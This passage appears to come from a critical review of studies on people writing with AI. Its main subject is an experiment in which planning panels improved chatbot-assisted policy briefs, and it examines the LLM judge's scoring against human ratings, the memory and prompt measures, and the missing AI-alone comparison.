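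The experiment had no AI-alone condition. Many participants took more than 75% of their sentences from the chatbot, so it is quite possible the chatbot would have done as well alone. *AI-AI co-creation outperforms human pairs in creative tasks* (2026) partly fills this gap. A single AI produced more creative solutions than pairs of people on two of three tasks, and two AIs working together did so on all three. But nobody in that experiment worked with an AI, so it can't show whether a person would have improved the AI's solutions.

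*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) has a fuller set of conditions. It divides the work into six steps and gives them all to people, all to AI agents, or all to AI except for one role (planning, writing, reviewing or revising), which a person takes. This design can show whether a person's involvement improves a story, and in which role.

### Scoring people and AI as a team

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, want developers to make much more use of "centaur evaluations", the joint tests of a person and an AI mentioned earlier. The name refers to the half-human creature of Greek myth. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, which presents the same project, requires each evaluation to specify who takes part, what they and the AI can see and do, and how to score the result. It summarises a model's performance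 as

Y = f(K, L)

where Y is the score, K is the amount of computing the AI may use and L is the person's time in minutes. The person alone is then f(0, L), the AI alone is f(K, 0) and the team is f(K, L). In the opening example, officers with the chatbot might take 20 minutes and score 7.0, while those with the better interface take 30 minutes and score 7.3. The second interface then gains 0.3 points for ten minutes of an officer's time. A council that produces hundreds of routine briefs might decline that trade, and one preparing a major reform would probably accept it.

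Including time makes the comparison fairer, but researchers can't calculate the value of an extra minute from how long people choose to work. Officers who are struggling may take longest, which would make extra time look harmful, so researchers have to assign different time limits at random. For an open-ended task, Y still comes from raters or a model, with all their biases.

Centaur evaluations remain rare, partly because studies with people are expensive and hard to reproduce. The lab says it is still preparing its own. *CentaurEval* (2025) compares people alone, AI alone and the two together on programming problems, which are easier to score than briefs.

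### Two interfaces to the same chatbot

*Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment very similar to the policy officer's afternoon of work. In one task, participants played a senior policy analyst and wrote a proposal on whether a city should adopt a four-day week for its employees. In the other, they advised a consulting client on introducing hybrid work. Everyone wrote both briefs using GPT-5.3 in a chat window beside an editable document, and the order varied between participants.

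A randomly chosen group also got planning panels for the first brief. After typing a request, a participant used one panel to specify the message, the reader, what the reader should do, the main objective and the level of detail. A second panel then offered approaches to the analysis, a structure and points to consider. The AI generated the options from the request, and the participant could change them. For the second brief, both groups had only the ordinary chat window, so any remaining difference between them would come from earlier use of the panels.

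The participants were US adults recruited online and paid £20 an hour, with a £20 bonus for each brief ranked in the top five. Of the 342 who started, 297 finished with usable data (153 with panels and 144 without) and produced 594 briefs. By chance, the group without panels was better educated: 36% had a master's degree or higher, compared with 23% of the group with panels. The analysis adjusted for people's use of AI and their own ratings of their writing skill, but not for education. If education helps people write briefs, this imbalance favored the group without panels.

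### Scoring 594 briefs

The rubric had seven criteria, each with a scale from 1 to 4:

- context and purpose
- clarity of the recommendation
- quality of the argument
- credibility of the evidence
- feasibility
- impact on the people affected
- organisation

To get a 4 for feasibility, for example, a brief needed a realistic plan with steps, a timeline or pilot, and a way to measure success. No criterion required anyone to check the facts. Raters might mark down a figure that looked doubtful, but a plausible but made-up one could still earn full marks for evidence.

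Some of the rubric's criteria also overlap with the content of the panels. The panels included a question about who the reader was and a suggested structure, and briefs earned credit under the rubric for addressing the decision-maker and being well organised. These criteria are reasonable, but the panels may have improved the qualities that the rubric measures more than the ones it leaves out.

GPT-5.4 scored every brief five times, and the researchers averaged the scores. When they first tried this, they noticed that briefs written with the panels had more headings and sections, and that the judge's scores varied with such features in ways that human ratings didn't explain. Before the final scoring, they therefore turned each heading into an ordinary line of text and removed all bold type, bullet points and indentation.

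People also rated a random sample of 117 briefs, with two raters for each. These raters were online workers too, and they saw the original formatting. Ten of the 117 briefs went into the judge's prompt as examples, which left 107 for checking the judge.

According to the judge, the panels raised the average score by 0.089 points on the four-point scale for the first brief (g = 0.29) and by 0.070 for the second (g = 0.21). A gain of 0.089 is about the same as one extra point on one of the seven criteria in six briefs out of ten. The improvement is real but small, and an individual reader might not notice it.

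People with the panels also spent longer on the first brief, 27.8 minutes compared with 16.4 for the others. Kewenig and colleagues found that adjusting for time left the estimated benefit unchanged, and that people who took longer didn't write better briefs. This makes it less likely that extra time alone explains the result, but doesn't rule it out, because participants chose how long to work. A stronger test would have some people spend eleven minutes on their own plan before using the ordinary chat window. Both groups took just under eleven minutes on the second brief, so the later advantage can't have come from spending longer on it.

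### What the human raters found

People and the judge broadly agreed about which briefs were better, with a correlation of 0.66. But the intraclass correlation, which also accounts for differences in how high or low their scores were, was 0.46. The judge used a narrower range of scores. When people rated one brief a point higher than another, the judge's scores for the two typically differed by less than 0.4.

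A check like this usually asks whether the judge exaggerated the benefit. Here people found a much larger benefit than the judge did:

| Who scored which briefs | Benefit for the first brief | Benefit for the second brief |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, all 594 | 0.089 | 0.070 |
| Judge, the 107 checked briefs | 0.068 | 0.066 |
| People, the same 107 | 0.440 | 0.433 |

The human estimates are imprecise because they come from only 52 first briefs and 55 second ones. The 95% confidence interval for the first estimate is 0.157 to 0.724. Both estimates still show a statistically significant benefit, and neither depends on the judge. The judge's estimates on the same 107 briefs were not significant.

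The judge's narrow range explains only part of the gap. Shrinking the human estimate of 0.440 in proportion gives 0.440 × 0.375 = 0.165, still more than twice the judge's 0.068. Formatting may account for some of the rest, since people saw the headings and the judge didn't. Kewenig and colleagues correctly conclude that the judge's estimate doesn't seem inflated compared with human opinion, but the headings may have inflated the human ratings. Having people rate the plain versions as well would show by how much.

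For the first brief, prediction-powered inference (the correction described earlier) would give a benefit of roughly 0.089 + (0.440 − 0.068) = 0.46. That would estimate what people think of the formatted briefs, including any effect of the headings.

People and the judge also disagreed about what had improved. People's scores rose by far the most for feasibility (1.20 points for the first brief), while the judge's feasibility scores for the same briefs barely rose (0.004). Across all the first briefs, the judge's scores showed the clearest gains in argument and evidence, where people's scores showed virtually none. The study therefore gives much stronger support to the claim that the panels improved the briefs overall than to any claim about how they improved them.

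### Prompts, memory and helpfulness

To see whether people had learned to prompt differently, the researchers examined everything each person typed while working on the second brief. GPT-5.4 rated this text from 0 to 3 on each of 13 features, such as whether the person named an audience or put the steps in order. People who had used the panels averaged 14.4 out of 39, and the others averaged 11.1.

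Anyone who pasted in a large part of the assignment got 0, because the researchers couldn't tell what that person had been thinking. This rule affected 37% of people who had used the panels and 44% of the others. That gap, which could easily be due to chance, accounts for about half of the difference in average scores. The rest comes from higher scores among people who wrote their own prompts. The rule is also severe, since someone who pasted in the assignment and added ten careful instructions would still get 0.

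Three researchers coded 60 of the prompt records by hand, and GPT-5.4's codes agreed moderately well with the average of theirs (an intraclass correlation of 0.66). But this check used a simpler version of the coding than the 39-point scale used for the result. The finding is plausible and might explain why the second briefs were better, but nobody has shown that the prompts caused the improvement.

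Three days later, 159 people returned for a memory test. Of those who had used the panels, 65% could name the topic of their first brief, compared with 46% of the others. For the second brief, the figures were 54% and 38%. The odds ratio for the first brief was 5.07 after adjustment, but about 2.2 when calculated from the raw percentages. The adjusted ratio comes from a model that estimates the change in odds for an individual, and its confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 21.

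About half of the people eligible for the test didn't take it. Return rates were almost the same in both groups (49.1% with panels and 49.7% without), and the result held when the researchers filled in the missing answers statistically. But different kinds of people could still have returned from each group.

The test itself is a bigger weakness. It asked only for the topic of each brief, and the researchers accepted either topic as an answer for both. Someone who remembered only the four-day week could write it twice and get full marks, so the result for the second brief adds little to the first. Remembering the topic also doesn't show that someone could defend their recommendation. The same survey asked people to write down everything they remembered about each proposal and to tick the benefits they had discussed. Those answers would be much better evidence of whether people had engaged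 with their work, but Kewenig and colleagues analysed only the question about topics.

People who had the panels rated the AI 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale and felt less in control. They also reported a higher workload, 4.7 out of 10 compared with 4.0, but only while they had the panels. Kewenig and colleagues call this "productive friction" and warn that judging a tool by its ease of use can understate its value.

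The warning is fair, but participants didn't necessarily misjudge the tool. They had no other version to compare it with and didn't know how their briefs would score. Someone who did know might still decide that eleven minutes was too long to spend for 0.09 points. If the human raters' figure of 0.44 is more accurate, the panels look much more worthwhile.

### Which conclusions survive

The study was not preregistered, so readers can't tell which decisions the researchers made before seeing the data. They had a good reason for removing the formatting after a first round of scoring, but they also had to choose a rule for pasted prompts and a measure of memory. Different choices could have changed the weaker results. The confidence interval for the benefit on the second brief, based on the judge's scores, starts at 0.004, so even a small change might have made that benefit non-significant.

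The benefit for the first brief is better supported. The judge found it without seeing the formatting, and so did human raters working independently. The lower helpfulness ratings are also convincing, because the difference was large compared with its margin of error. The benefit for the second brief is likely but less certain. People wrote that brief in the same session, so the result doesn't show whether the benefit would last into the following month. The memory result is best treated as a reason to run a proper test.

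None of this shows that people contributed anything to the briefs that GPT-5.3 couldn't have provided alone. For the second brief, 40% of participants pasted in much of the assignment, as a researcher would to set up the simplest AI-alone condition. If the model alone scored higher than both groups, the panels would have made people's involvement less harmful but not useful.

The researchers could still find out cheaply by giving GPT-5.3 each assignment a hundred times, removing the formatting and having the same judge score the results, with people rating a sample. They could also have the model fill in the planning panels itself. If the resulting briefs were as good as the ones people planned, the benefit would come from having a plan at all. If people's plans led to better briefs, that would be evidence that their own goals and judgement had improved the work.
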